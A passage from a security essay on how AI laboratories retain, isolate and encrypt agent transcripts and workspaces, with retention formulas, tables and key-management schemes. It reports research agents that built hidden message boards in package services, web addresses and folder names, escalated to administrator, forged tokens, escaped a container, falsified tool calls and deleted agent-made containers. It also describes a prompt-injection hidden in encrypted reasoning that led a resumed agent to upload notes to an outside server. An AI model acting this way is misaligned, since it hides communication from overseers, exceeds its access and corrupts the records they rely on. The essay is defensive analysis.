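When the record is *a* days old, its daily benefit has fallen to b₀e^(−βa), and the loss from a theft has fallen to ℓ₀e^(−δa). The company should keep the record while

b₀e^(−βa) > λℓ₀e^(−δa) + c.

Storing text is cheap, so c can be left out. If the benefit starts out larger than the expected loss and shrinks faster (β > δ), the two become equal at

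T = ln(b₀/λℓ₀) / (β − δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. On the first day in the example, the company gains $10,000 and faces an expected loss of $1,000, which is the $10 million multiplied by the 1-in-10,000 chance. The initial ratio is 10, and T comes to about 114 days. By then both amounts have fallen to about $720. From that day on, the expected loss is always the larger of the two, so the company has no reason to wait.

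Holding costs would shorten the time limit for keeping the record. If guarding it and searching it in response to lawsuits cost $200 a day, the limit would be about 102 days.

The formula is most useful for showing which estimates matter. Doubling the initial ratio adds only 34 days to the limit. But the chance of theft is so hard to estimate that a company could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true chance is ten times lower, the ratio is 100 and the limit becomes 228 days. If it is ten times higher, the benefit never exceeds the expected loss and the company should not store the record.

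The limit is also sensitive to how quickly the benefit fades. If the benefit halves every 60 days instead of every 30, T rises from 114 days to 266. A laboratory can at least measure this rate, by logging how old transcripts are when engineers and investigators open them. It would have to do so before introducing a short limit, which would delete older transcripts that people might still have opened.

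Even good figures of this kind would not account for the rare request that matters most, because the formula averages the benefit over many records, most of which nobody will read again. A transcript of misconduct may seem worthless for two or three months, as OpenAI's earliest ones might have before July 2026, and then become the company's most valuable record. Once an alert arrives, the average no longer applies to the records connected with it.

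### Records that become safer with age

The formula assumes that a record loses its usefulness to the laboratory faster than it loses its value to a thief. This is plausible for a transcript of routine debugging. Some other records lose their value to a thief faster, such as the results of an expensive experiment on a design that rivals have since overtaken, or transcripts that bear on an unresolved question about an agent's conduct.

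If the benefit fades more slowly than the loss (β < δ), the case for keeping the record gets stronger over time. A record worth keeping on the first day remains worth keeping, at least until its benefit drops below the cost of storage. Deleting the oldest records first would then remove the safest ones and leave the most dangerous. If the two rates are equal, the ratio of benefit to loss never changes, and the company should either keep the record indefinitely or not store it.

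The harder case is a record that starts out too dangerous to keep. Suppose its benefit begins at $500 a day and halves every 720 days, while its expected loss begins at $1,000 a day and halves every 240 days. The expected loss is larger than the benefit for the first 360 days and smaller after that.

This record is worth keeping from the start, because over its whole life the benefit is about $519,000 and the expected loss about $346,000. Comparing the two amounts day by day would lead the company to delete the record at once and permanently lose its benefit in later years. The company should instead keep the record and put its effort into guarding it during the first year.

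### What a single theft exposes

The formula compares gains and losses for one record. A security team may also want to know how much of the archive's total value a thief could steal in one breach.

Assume that the laboratory produces the same amount of text every day, and that each record's value to a thief halves every h days. In an archive that goes back indefinitely, the newest h days of records hold half of the total value, the h days before them hold a quarter, and so on. If the laboratory deletes everything older than T days, the share it leaves exposed is

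1 − 2^(−T/h).

With h = 240 days, a 30-day limit exposes about 8% of what a permanent archive would.

| Retention limit | Value halves every 120 days | Every 240 days | Every 720 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 90 days | 41% | 23% | 8% |
| 180 days | 65% | 41% | 16% |
| 365 days | 88% | 65% | 30% |

The 240 days are an assumption, suggested by an estimate RAND cites that computing needs halve every eight months. That estimate describes progress across the field, not how long a stolen transcript stays useful. Some content, such as a password, may lose all its value in a day.

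A retention limit removes a larger share of the logs' value to a thief when secrets last longer, because a permanent archive would accumulate more old records that are still valuable. The value of the remaining records hardly changes. With a 30-day limit, a thief gets the equivalent of about 29 days of fresh records whether a record's value halves every 240 days or every 720.

The assumption of steady output makes short limits look better than they are, because laboratories are using more agents. If the volume of text doubled every 180 days, recent records would make up much more of the archive. A thief could then take about 46% of the archive's value under a 90-day limit, instead of 23%, even though the laboratory would be deleting just as much old text.

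A legal hold also weakens the limit. Suppose a company with a 30-day limit had to stop all deletion for 136 days, the same length of time that OpenAI had to save new logs. By the end, the company's oldest transcripts would be 166 days old. With steady output and h = 240 days, the exposed share would have risen from 8% to 38%.

### Intruders who stay

The figures for a single theft are based on a thief who copies the archive once and leaves. A patient intruder can keep copying new transcripts as agents write them. Someone who stays for D days gets the T days of records already there plus D days of new ones, or about T + D days in all. Deleting a transcript after 30 days doesn't help if the intruder has already copied it.

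How much this matters depends on how long intruders go unnoticed. In the break-ins that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated for clients in 2024, the median intruder went unnoticed for 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, gave the warning. It was 5 days in the many ransomware cases where the attackers revealed themselves by demanding money.

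The overall median probably understates how long someone stealing research would go undetected, because such a thief has no reason to reveal the intrusion with a ransom note. In September 2025, Google's threat researchers described a suspected Chinese campaign against American law firms, software providers and technology companies, in which intruders using BRICKSTORM malware went undetected for an average of 393 days. IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations found that it took an average of 241 days to discover and contain a breach, but that figure includes the time spent removing the intruder. None of these figures includes intrusions that nobody has found.

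The table below uses 11 and 393 days from these findings and adds 90 days as a middle case. For each limit, it shows the value an intruder would take as a percentage of what the same intruder would take from a company that deletes nothing. It assumes steady output and h = 240 days, and it counts each new transcript at full value because the intruder copies it the day the agent writes it.

| Time inside | 30-day limit | 90-day limit | 180-day limit | 365-day limit |
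|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick copy | 8% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 11 days | 11% | 25% | 42% | 66% |
| 90 days | 27% | 39% | 53% | 72% |
| 393 days | 57% | 64% | 72% | 84% |

Short retention limits work almost as well against an 11-day intrusion as they do against a quick theft. But in a 393-day intrusion, cutting the limit from 180 days to 30 reduces the thief's haul only from 72% to 57%. The laboratory would lose five months of evidence for that reduction, and finding the intruder sooner might protect it more.

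A short limit still forces a thief to take more risks. An intruder could copy a year of transcripts from a permanent archive in one visit. If the company keeps only 30 days of transcripts, the intruder has to stay for another 335 days to collect a year's worth, and could be caught on any of them. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing the intruder each day, only about 3% of intruders would last that long.

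This argument works only if the company has a reasonable chance of detecting the copying, and a careful spy with a valid employee account may be much less likely to be caught on any given day. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, about 72% of such spies would go undetected for the full 335 days. An intruder might also not need to stay that long, since the newest month of transcripts may contain the method they want.

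Long intrusions are also a reason to keep access records longer than transcripts. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the victims' logs no longer went back to the start of the break-in, so investigators could not establish how the intruders got in. If a laboratory deleted its access logs on the same 30-day schedule as its transcripts, it might find an intruder after a year and be unable to tell which research had been stolen in the first eleven months.

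## Ephemeral workspaces and expiring copies

Besides setting a retention limit, a laboratory can use ephemeral workspaces to keep some copies from piling up. The working copy of the code, the downloaded data and the temporary files disappear with the workspace, but the transcript usually remains on the orchestration platform.

### From a clean image to destruction

A workspace is usually a container, which is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine, or a virtual machine, which runs its own operating system. The workspace for the agent in the learning-rate example would go through six steps. The last column lists suggestions for who should make each decision.

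| Step | What the platform does | What survives | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Loads a clean software image | The image, which later workspaces reuse | The platform team |
| Fetch | Downloads the training script and one dataset | Download logs, and copies in shared caches | The owners of the code and data |
| Issue credentials | Creates keys that expire within hours | A record of each key and its use | The security team |
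| Run | Carries out the agent's commands | The transcript, and experiment logs on the cluster | The platform team, through its logging rules |
| Export | Copies out the code, settings, results and report | The exported files | The researcher, before the run starts |
| Destroy | Deletes the workspace's disk and memory | Anything already copied elsewhere | Nobody, unless an investigator stops it |

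The image is clean only if nobody has tampered with its source. On July 9, in the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in, an agent altered a shared cache so that the name of a trusted image pointed to one the agents had made. OpenAI found no evidence that any workspace ran the substitute. A platform that requests images by digest instead of by name should catch such a swap.

Fetching only the files a task needs is hard because an agent often discovers partway through which ones it needs. The platform can start the agent with the training script and make it request anything else. Strict rules for granting these requests slow research down, but loose ones let the whole repository end up in every workspace. Whatever the agent opens also goes into its long-lived transcript, so downloading fewer files makes that record less sensitive too.

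Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a level 3 control that gives administrators short-lived access for a stated reason, such as a support ticket, and revokes it automatically. A platform can handle agents' credentials the same way. If a key expires after three hours, a thief who finds it in a transcript the next day can't use it.

Expiry fails as a safeguard if an agent can exchange its credential for one that grants more access or lasts longer. Many of OpenAI's research containers used the same shared credential for the internal package service. On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in the service to turn that credential into an administrator's token. On July 9, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, it issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than any research run.

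The researcher should choose the exports before the run because an agent that picks them afterwards is choosing the evidence about its own work. In the schedule example, the agent could export the two winning variants and leave out the nine that lost. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add an operating-system check that labels every file derived from a sensitive one, including intermediate files, and blocks the agent from writing it to an unapproved place unless someone logs an exemption.

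The platform should destroy each workspace itself, even when a run crashes, because abandoned workspaces will accumulate if cleanup is left to the agent or the researcher. Ordinary deletion can also leave data on a disk until something overwrites it. If the workspace is encrypted, destroying the key makes the leftover data unreadable.

### Joining sensitive parts at run time

An ephemeral workspace limits how long copies last. *Just-in-time coalescing*, a level 3 control that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, also limits how long the complete secret exists in one place. The build system assembles the sensitive components only for a specific job, then removes the assembled version or restricts access to it.

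For example, a company could store its learning-rate schedule, its data mixture and its optimiser (the code that updates the model's weights) in three repositories with different access lists. When a training job starts, the build system fetches all three and combines them. If the combined copy exists for two hours a day, an intruder who checks that storage once at a random moment has about an 8% chance of finding it, but one who stays for a full day will find it.

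The build system becomes a more attractive target, since its account can fetch all three parts at any time. Logging can also put the parts back together, because many training programs print their full settings when they start. If the agent reads that output, the transcript contains the assembled recipe. The laboratory would have to keep such output in the experiment log, under tighter access, and show the agent only the measurements it needs.

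### Copies that expire

People also make copies outside the workspace. An engineer comparing 200 failed runs may export their transcripts to a folder and forget to delete it. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for working copies that expire automatically. A copy becomes unreadable after a set time, at the end of a project or when it loses contact with the company's network. Only designated storage systems may hold permanent copies.

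Having files expire when a machine loses its network connection suits a laptop that might be stolen, but it can destroy evidence in an investigation. Responders often disconnect a suspect machine to contain an intruder, so they need a way to suspend expiry first.

Expiry also doesn't delete text that has been copied elsewhere. A person can photograph the screen. An agent that reads an expiring document puts its contents into a transcript, which can be kept for a year even if the document expires in seven days. To prevent this, the platform would have to give the transcript the shortest retention period of anything the agent read, which would often delete it before an engineer or investigator needed it. Restricting who can read the transcript seems a better compromise.

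The case for run-time assembly and expiring copies is based on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not report how many thefts either prevents.

### The package service that outlived the containers

OpenAI gave each research run its own container, with a command line and tools. But the containers downloaded software from the same package service, and files an agent left there remained after its container was gone.

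On May 12, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note on the service asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file, and agents exploring the service began to find notes like this one. The shared credential already let them write to the service, so they could build their message board without exploiting a security flaw.

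Making the service read-only would have blocked these notes, but it might not stop every message. OpenAI describes a pattern in which agents put messages into web addresses that then appeared on a shared index page. If a service displays the addresses an agent has requested, the agent can leave a message without permission to save files. A laboratory therefore has to check what each agent's requests make visible to other agents, as well as which files each agent can write.

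Rebuilding the service removed the old board, but agents soon started another. The new version came online early on July 6, and on July 8 agents began writing messages in folder names. According to OpenAI, the model behind these agents had been in training while the first board existed. The habit of looking for such a channel had probably survived in the model's weights, even though the platform had wiped the containers.

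The service's cache also preserved material from the attack. On July 19, agents running on a different model found a signing key there, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging access tokens. Anyone on the network could read that part of the cache without logging in. The agents used the material to make themselves administrators again. They did not need to keep a program running on the service between visits because they could create a new credential at any time.

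OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories on the service on July 20, and the company later removed the service from its research containers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a less drastic step at level 4, minimising the databases, file systems and services that sensitive compartments share. Agents within a compartment could still pass notes, and the company would have to run several copies of each service. Clearing the cache after every run would stop notes from lasting but would require repeated downloads.

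The leftovers also helped investigators, because the message board that OpenAI copied on July 20 let outsiders check how complete their set of transcripts was. If the service had wiped itself after every run, the agents would have had no board to find, but any messages they did exchange might have been much harder to reconstruct.

### Other stores that last longer

The package service was unusual because agents used it to communicate. Several ordinary stores also keep material from a workspace that no longer exists.

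| Store | What it may keep | Why destroying the workspace doesn't clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Caches | Packages, datasets and pieces of images | Later runs reuse them to save time |
| Build artifacts | Compiled programs and packaged code | Other teams or jobs may depend on them |
| Monitoring copies | Transcripts, commands and network records | Reviewers read them after the run |
| Snapshots | The contents of a disk or of memory at one moment | The storage system treats each one as a separate object |
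| Backups | Earlier versions of any of these | They follow their own schedule |

Disk copies need as much protection as the original disk. During the July 19 intrusion, OpenAI's agents created a container with high privileges and used it to open a clone of a machine's disk. They could read the clone without touching the machine itself.

A laboratory can test whether its workspaces are ephemeral by placing a unique, harmless string in one, deleting the workspace, and searching every other data store for the string a day later. Each store that contains it needs an owner and an expiry date; otherwise, deleting the workspace gives a false sense of security.

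### What disappears with the workspace

Destroying a workspace erases its memory, its temporary files and the state of its running programs. An investigator may want to know which program started another, which network connections were open, or what a script had decrypted in memory. The transcript may not contain any of this if the agent started a program in the background and never printed its output.

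Some traces remain on the machine that ran the container, in the control system and in network logs, but often only briefly. Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts, stops and moves them automatically. CNCF's *The session that left no record* (2026) gives a small example of the information Kubernetes discards. An engineer who opens a temporary debugging session inside a failing workload may see the only direct evidence of the fault. After later updates to the workload, Kubernetes no longer reports how long the session lasted, which container it examined or its exit code, a number that can record what the engineer found.

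A deliberate attacker can leave even less behind. In *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction*, Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues (2026) staged an attack on a web server in a container. A short program read secrets from the server's memory, sent them over the network and ended without saving a file. Neither the container's logs nor its files showed what the program had done.

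The researchers had also taken 19 snapshots of the container over 43 seconds. They used these to recover the program's code, the address it had contacted and the data it had sent. In another test, two snapshots four seconds apart exposed a malicious database query, including text that encryption would have hidden from anyone watching the network. But the method doesn't work if someone deletes the container before the first snapshot.

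Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much evidence investigators lose when short-lived containers end. The nearest figures are about how long containers last. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* found that 74% of its customers' containers lived for five minutes or less, and 60% for a minute or less. Sysdig sells security monitoring for containers, so it has an interest in making the problem look urgent. Most of these containers probably did routine jobs that nobody will ever investigate.

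An agent's workspace may last for hours or days, though an agent can also start a container for a single test. Investigators have much more evidence than after an ordinary break-in, because the agent's transcript contains the commands and often the reasons for them. The missing memory and process records matter most when the transcript may be false or incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, some transcripts contained falsified tool calls, and others lost part of the run when a workspace reset. A list of the programs that had actually run would help in both situations.

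### Saving evidence before it goes

The cheapest remedy is to stream logs out of the workspace during the run. A small program records each command, new process and network connection in a separate log store, so a crash or scheduled wipe loses at most the last few seconds of logs. The workspace should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete them. Otherwise, agents could use the log store as another message board or edit their own records.

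Streaming adds to what a thief could steal, by an amount that depends on what is streamed. Process names and network addresses reveal little about the research. If the platform streams every file as it changes, it keeps a copy of the workspace in long-term storage and loses most of the benefit of destroying the original.

Snapshots capture the memory that logs miss. Stoyanov and colleagues reduced the size of snapshots by saving only the memory that had changed since the previous one. For the NGINX web server, this cut the storage per snapshot from 217 MB to 15 MB. Each snapshot includes a digest of the one before it, so an investigator can detect later alterations.

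Stoyanov and colleagues describe the performance overhead as minimal, but their measurements suggest it would not be under continuous use. Each snapshot paused NGINX for about 1.2 seconds. Taking one every three seconds would stop the server about 40% of the time and produce 18 GB of snapshots an hour. Taking snapshots only after an alert would avoid most of this overhead. They designed the system with alerts in mind, but they tested it at fixed intervals and left automatic adjustment of the snapshot frequency to future work.

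They tested only two light workloads and no model training. Training uses far more memory, and they warn that interactions with GPU drivers can make a snapshot fail. Two full snapshots of a workspace using 64 GB of memory would take up more space than the 120 GB given earlier as a low estimate for a day of transcripts from 30,000 agents.

Snapshots also conflict with some controls against theft. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for programs to clear sensitive data from memory after use, where feasible. A snapshot taken before the clearing preserves that data, but waiting until afterwards may lose what the investigator needs. A snapshot of a training job could also contain the full recipe that the build system had assembled for a few hours, along with any passwords and keys in memory. Using short-lived keys reduces the risk from stolen keys, because most will have expired before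 a thief can use them.

Snapshots have to start automatically. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Agents created containers at about 16:35, and by 17:11 agent-created containers and their storage had been deleted. A single snapshot at 12:03 would have missed the containers created later, so the platform needs to keep taking snapshots, including of new containers, until a responder takes over.

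Even then, the snapshots are only as trustworthy as the system that takes them. Stoyanov and colleagues assume the attacker has not taken control of the host machine's operating system. OpenAI's agents broke that assumption on July 19, when they escaped a container and gained full control of the host machine. For agents this capable, it would be safer to run each workspace in a virtual machine and take the snapshot from outside it.

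The last remedy is to delay destroying workspaces. A monitor that reads transcripts after the run can't save a workspace the platform has already destroyed, so the platform must hold every workspace briefly and the flagged ones for longer. Suppose 1,000 workspaces of 50 GB each end every day, and the monitor takes two hours and flags two in every thousand. The flag rate is at the top of the range reported for Anthropic's monitor, and the other figures are invented.

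| Policy | Ended workspaces in storage | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy all at once | None | None |
| Hold all for 2 hours | About 83 | 4.2 TB |
| Hold all for 2 hours, then flagged ones for 14 days | About 111 | 5.6 TB |
| Hold all for 14 days | 14,000 | 700 TB |

Holding only the flagged workspaces for two weeks exposes less than 1% of the data that holding every workspace would. But flagged workspaces are more likely to contain stolen keys or working attack code, so the platform should disconnect these workspaces from the network, cancel their credentials and let only investigators open them.

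Even a two-week hold may be too short. One that began with OpenAI's June 27 alert would have ended on July 11, eight days before the alert that led to the full investigation. A safer rule is to keep a flagged workspace until a named person has reviewed it and recorded a reason for destroying it.

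## Encryption at rest and deletion by destroying keys

A laboratory that keeps transcripts for months, and flagged workspaces until someone has reviewed them, ends up with many stored copies of its research. Encryption at rest makes a stolen copy useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. It also lets the laboratory destroy the key to delete records whose copies it can no longer find.

### How envelope encryption works

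*Envelope encryption* uses two layers of keys. A *data key* encrypts a single record, and a *master key* encrypts the data keys. This avoids two problems a company would have if it encrypted its whole archive with one key. Every program that read a transcript would need a copy of that key, and replacing it would mean re-encrypting the whole archive, which is 44 TB for a year of transcripts on the low estimate.

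When the agent in the learning-rate example finishes, the platform stores its transcript in four steps:

1. The platform asks a key service for a new data key, which is a random number 32 bytes long.
2. The key service returns the data key in two forms, one ready to use and one that it has encrypted, or "wrapped", with the master key.
3. The platform encrypts the transcript with the usable key, then clears that key from its memory.
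4. The platform saves the encrypted transcript and the wrapped key together.

A week later, an engineer wants to read the transcript. Her software sends the wrapped key to the key service, which checks who she is and whether she is allowed to read that project's records. If she is, the service logs the request, unwraps the key and returns it. Her software then decrypts the transcript.

The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that wraps and unwraps keys internally. An intruder on a neighbouring server may be able to send requests to the device but can't copy the master key. To replace the master key, the service rewraps the data keys, which take up only 32 MB per million, and doesn't have to re-encrypt the transcripts.

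### Which thefts it stops

| What the thief controls | Can the thief read the transcripts? |
|---|---|
| A disk taken from the data centre | No, because it holds only encrypted transcripts and wrapped keys |
| A copied backup | No, unless somebody also backed up usable keys |
| A vendor's storage | No, if the vendor can't unwrap the keys |
| An engineer's account | Yes, every transcript that the engineer may read |
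| The monitoring system | Yes, every transcript that it may check |
| An agent that searches past runs | Yes, whatever the agent may read |

Encryption protects backups and forgotten copies well. It protects much less against a stolen employee account or an insider like Linwei Ding, because the key service would decrypt the keys for either.

Encryption also fails if somebody stores the key beside the data, as with the signing key that OpenAI's agents found in a shared cache.

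Even when a thief has a valid account, the key service can limit how many transcripts they decrypt. Every transcript has its own data key, so someone who wants 5,000 transcripts has to make 5,000 requests. If the account's owner normally opens 20 a day, the service can raise an alert or refuse the requests. But a slow thief would escape this check. Ding's 2,000 pages would fill only about 13 long transcripts, and no sensible limit would stop an engineer from opening one or two a month.

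### How much one master key opens

A thief who gets permission to use a master key can unwrap every data key under it. The damage therefore depends on how many records share that master key.

Suppose a company has 40 equal-sized research projects that together produce 120 GB of transcripts a day, and it keeps the transcripts for a year.

| Scope of each master key | Master keys in a year | What one of them opens |
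|---|---|---|
| The whole archive | 1 | 44 TB |
| One project | 40 | 1.1 TB |
| One day | 365 | 120 GB |
| One project on one day | 14,600 | 3 GB |

If a thief takes over an account that is allowed to read the last 30 days of one project, the narrowest keys limit the theft to 90 GB, or 0.2% of the archive. With a single master key, the company can still set rules for which transcripts each account may open, but one mistake in those rules could expose all 44 TB.

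Narrow keys reduce the amount a thief can take but don't make the records each key unlocks less valuable. Three gigabytes is still more than 500 million words, and if the project made its best discovery that day, those records may be all a thief needs.

Narrow keys also give little protection if one account can use all of them. The monitoring system's account is the most likely to have that access because the system has to read transcripts from every project. But it needs each transcript for only a few hours, so its account could be limited to the keys for the current and previous day. A thief who took over the account would then get 240 GB, about half a percent of the archive. Reviewers who needed older transcripts could request those keys separately.

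Having so many keys slows work down. An engineer looking for every run that failed with the same error might need keys for several projects and months, and somebody has to decide whether she should have them. If the company handles such requests badly, staff will ask for permanent access to everything, and once they have it, the 14,600 keys will protect the logs little better than a single key would.

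### Compartments, split keys and second approvers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. Their framework divides information, staff and systems more and more strictly from level 2 to level 5, so that fewer places hold an insight and fewer people know all of it.

The laboratory can give each compartment of an encrypted archive its own master keys and its own list of people who may use them. This keeps two compartments separate even when they share a disk or a backup, because someone who copies both sets of records but has permission for only one can't read the other. The compartments should also have different administrators, because if one person can change every access list, a thief needs only that person's account to reach every compartment.

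A laboratory can also split its most important keys mathematically so that no single person can use or recover them. In a 2-of-3 split, the software marks the key as a height on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a random straight line through that point, and gives each of three holders a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can use their points to redraw the line and find the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from it to every possible key. The real calculation uses a finite set of numbers instead of a continuous line. A 3-of-5 split works the same way with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

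A 3-of-5 split protects against both theft and loss. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of having a share stolen in a given year, the chance that thieves get at least three shares is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a key that one person holds. The company can also lose two shares and still recover the key. The 0.12% figure depends on the holders being independent, so it doesn't apply if all five shares are in the same password manager, where they are no safer than one key.

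Splitting suits keys that people rarely need, such as the backup copy of a master key, because assembling three people every time an engineer opens a transcript would be impractical. For individual requests, a company can use *two-person access*, in which the key service waits for a second person's approval before unwrapping a key. This would be practical for the few flagged cases that reach human reviewers, or for an engineer who wants to export 200 transcripts, but not for every transcript that a monitor reads.

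Two-person access is weaker than a split key in one respect. An administrator who controls the key service may be able to turn off the approval rule, whereas no software setting can replace a missing key share. Two-person access also depends on the second person reviewing the request, which a busy colleague might not do.

### Encrypted reasoning that others could read

A thief may not need a key if they can use the service that decrypts the records. This happened in 2026 with the reasoning of models sold by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

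These companies encrypt a model's raw reasoning so customers can't read it, and return it as a block. The customer's software sends the block back with the next request so the model can continue from it, and the company doesn't have to store the reasoning between requests. But developers save the blocks in their agents' transcripts, and some publish those transcripts.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes testing the blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026. He reports that he couldn't read or alter them, but that both services accepted a block moved to a different conversation, even one in another customer's account. He inferred that each company was probably using one key for all its customers. In one test, a social security number from the original conversation appeared in the new one, but he couldn't find a way to extract secrets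 reliably. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his report.

In the summer of 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues) described a way to recover the text of encrypted reasoning blocks without breaking the cipher or stealing a key. A company's strongest models resist requests to reveal their reasoning, but its cheaper models had weaker safeguards and could often read the same blocks. The researchers used the cheaper models to recover the text, with only an ordinary customer's account.

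The recovered text seems close to the original. For 120 programming problems per model, the researchers compared its length with the amount of reasoning the company reported. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and 82% to 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the expected length. A text of the right length can still contain errors, and the researchers had no original to check it against.

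They then collected 6,708 agent transcripts that developers had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and decoded the 315,320 blocks in them. The blocks contained 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 items of personal data. These totals include benchmark runs, some of which gave the agent an invented person's details. The genuine sessions alone contained 62 API keys (passwords that programs use), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. A language model did the labelling, so the counts are approximate.

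Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but an average transcript had 47 blocks, and 4.9% of transcripts leaked something. Removing secrets from the visible text would not have been enough, because 64 of the 704 sensitive items in the genuine sessions appeared nowhere in the text the developer could see. Some of the leaks came from attempts to remove secrets. When a developer asked an agent to remove them from a project, the model listed them in its hidden reasoning.

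A laboratory that runs its research agents on its own models can read their reasoning and scan it for secrets, but one that uses another company's model can't scan the encrypted blocks in its transcripts. Panfilov and colleagues advise removing these blocks before sharing a transcript.

Their work also gives some idea of what stolen reasoning is worth as training data. They estimate that decoding 10,000 blocks would cost about $720, or 7 cents each. They also describe an earlier experiment in which other researchers trained a small open model on a larger model's output. The small model solved 68.4% of a set of maths problems when trained on the answers alone, and 76.0% when trained on the answers and an approximate reconstruction of the reasoning. The larger model's real reasoning might help more, but the experiment tested maths, not research.

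An attacker could also hide instructions in the blocks. Panfilov and colleagues planted one in the encrypted reasoning of a run from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve language models. When an agent resumed the run, it kept notes on its research methods and uploaded them to an outside server after every change. A monitor that read only the visible transcript would not have found the instruction, though it might have noticed the uploads. Laboratories should therefore treat old runs that agents resume as cautiously as web pages that agents read.

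### What the providers changed

All three companies acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. In a post for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues explain that the main fix was to tie each block to the conversation and model that produced it. According to its support pages, Anthropic also checks which account a block came from. If that account isn't linked to the customer's, the service continues without the reasoning. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same organisation, so this check alone wouldn't keep one team from using another team's blocks.

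Nobody appears to have published a replication. Other researchers have told the team about similar techniques, and Green's earlier tests independently support the finding that blocks worked across accounts. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, obtained similar text from several leading models in September, but they used a different method that doesn't test the original result.

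Panfilov and colleagues warn that encrypted reasoning is only "semi-hidden", because the model has to read it to continue. A laboratory's archive has the same weakness if agents can search it, because encryption can't stop an agent from repeating what it is allowed to read.

When the platform encrypts a transcript, it can attach a label naming the project, the run and the date. With authenticated encryption, nobody can change the label without making decryption fail. The key service can compare the label with the requester's permissions and refuse the request if they don't match. An agent working on one project then can't open a transcript from another, even if somebody has copied the file into the wrong folder.

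### Deletion without finding the copies

Deleting a file often leaves parts of it behind. *The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) lists backups, swap space (disk space used as extra memory) and data that forensic tools can recover. With cryptographic erasure, a company can ignore these copies if they are encrypted and it can destroy the key.

*A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) describes how to delete files from backup tapes by destroying their encryption keys. Many institutions backed up their whole file system every month and kept the tapes permanently, sometimes in another building. To delete one file, an operator would have had to load every tape that contained it, and might well have missed one. Boneh and Lipton proposed encrypting each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. When the user wanted to delete the file, the computer would erase the key, which would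 make every copy on tape unreadable without anyone having to load the tapes.

The keys could also expire automatically. In one example, the computer creates a new key for a document every month and keeps only the previous 12. Copies more than a year old become unreadable, but the user can still restore newer ones.

Backing up the keys was the hard part, because if the list of keys went onto the tapes unencrypted, anyone with an old tape could recover a key that the computer had erased. Boneh and Lipton solved this by encrypting the list with a new master key at every backup and destroying the previous master key. With daily backups, a deleted file became permanently unreadable within 24 hours.

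They also suggested splitting the master key among outside servers, several of which would have to cooperate to recover it after a disk crash. Splitting the key makes deletion more reliable too. With a 3-of-5 scheme, two servers that secretly kept their old shares could not bring back a deleted file.

A company with 40 projects, one master key per project per day and a 90-day limit would destroy 40 keys each day, one for each project's transcripts that have reached the limit. Those transcripts then become unreadable, including the copies in old backups. If a lawsuit concerns one project, the company can keep that project's keys and go on destroying the other 39 each day. If the whole archive used one key, destroying it to delete a single day's transcripts would make all the others unreadable too.

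Sometimes the company needs to keep only a few transcripts from a day, perhaps because the monitor flagged them. Before destroying the day's key, it can wrap the data keys of those transcripts with a separate master key for investigations, without re-encrypting the transcripts.

A legal hold has to cover keys as well as files. Boneh and Lipton thought an institution might want to revoke backups more than three years old to prevent lawsuits over old data. A company that deleted the keys to such backups when it could already expect a lawsuit would be destroying evidence, even if it kept every encrypted file.

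### When destroying a key is enough

The US government's main guide to erasing storage is SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 one in September 2025. It now refers readers to other standards for most ways of erasing data, but it has a new section on cryptographic erasure. According to NIST (2025), the revision allows more types of key, covers how to wipe the keys themselves, and clarifies when a company may rely on keys that somebody else manages. The last change matters to a laboratory that rents its key service from a cloud provider, because the laboratory can't inspect the provider's backups.

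The July 2025 draft of NIST's guidelines describes erasure as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The effort a thief would need to recover cryptographically erased data depends on several conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The platform encrypted the record before first saving it | An earlier, unencrypted version is still on a disk |
| The company has destroyed every copy of the key | A backup of the key service still contains it |
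| No program has kept a usable data key | A cache or a memory snapshot contains one |
| No readable copy of the record remains | An engineer exported the transcript to a folder |
| No search index or embedding remains | The search system can still find and display passages |
| The cipher holds | Someone discovers a weakness years later |

The condition about copies of the key is hard to meet because a company that keeps only one copy of a master key risks losing every transcript encrypted under it. Perlman's *File System Design with Assured Delete* describes the problem as keeping keys safe for a set time and then reliably destroying every copy, and proposes paying an outside service to do this. The company also has to count the time it keeps backups of its keys. If it destroys a key after 90 days but keeps backups of the key service for another 35, the transcripts remain recoverable for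 125 days.

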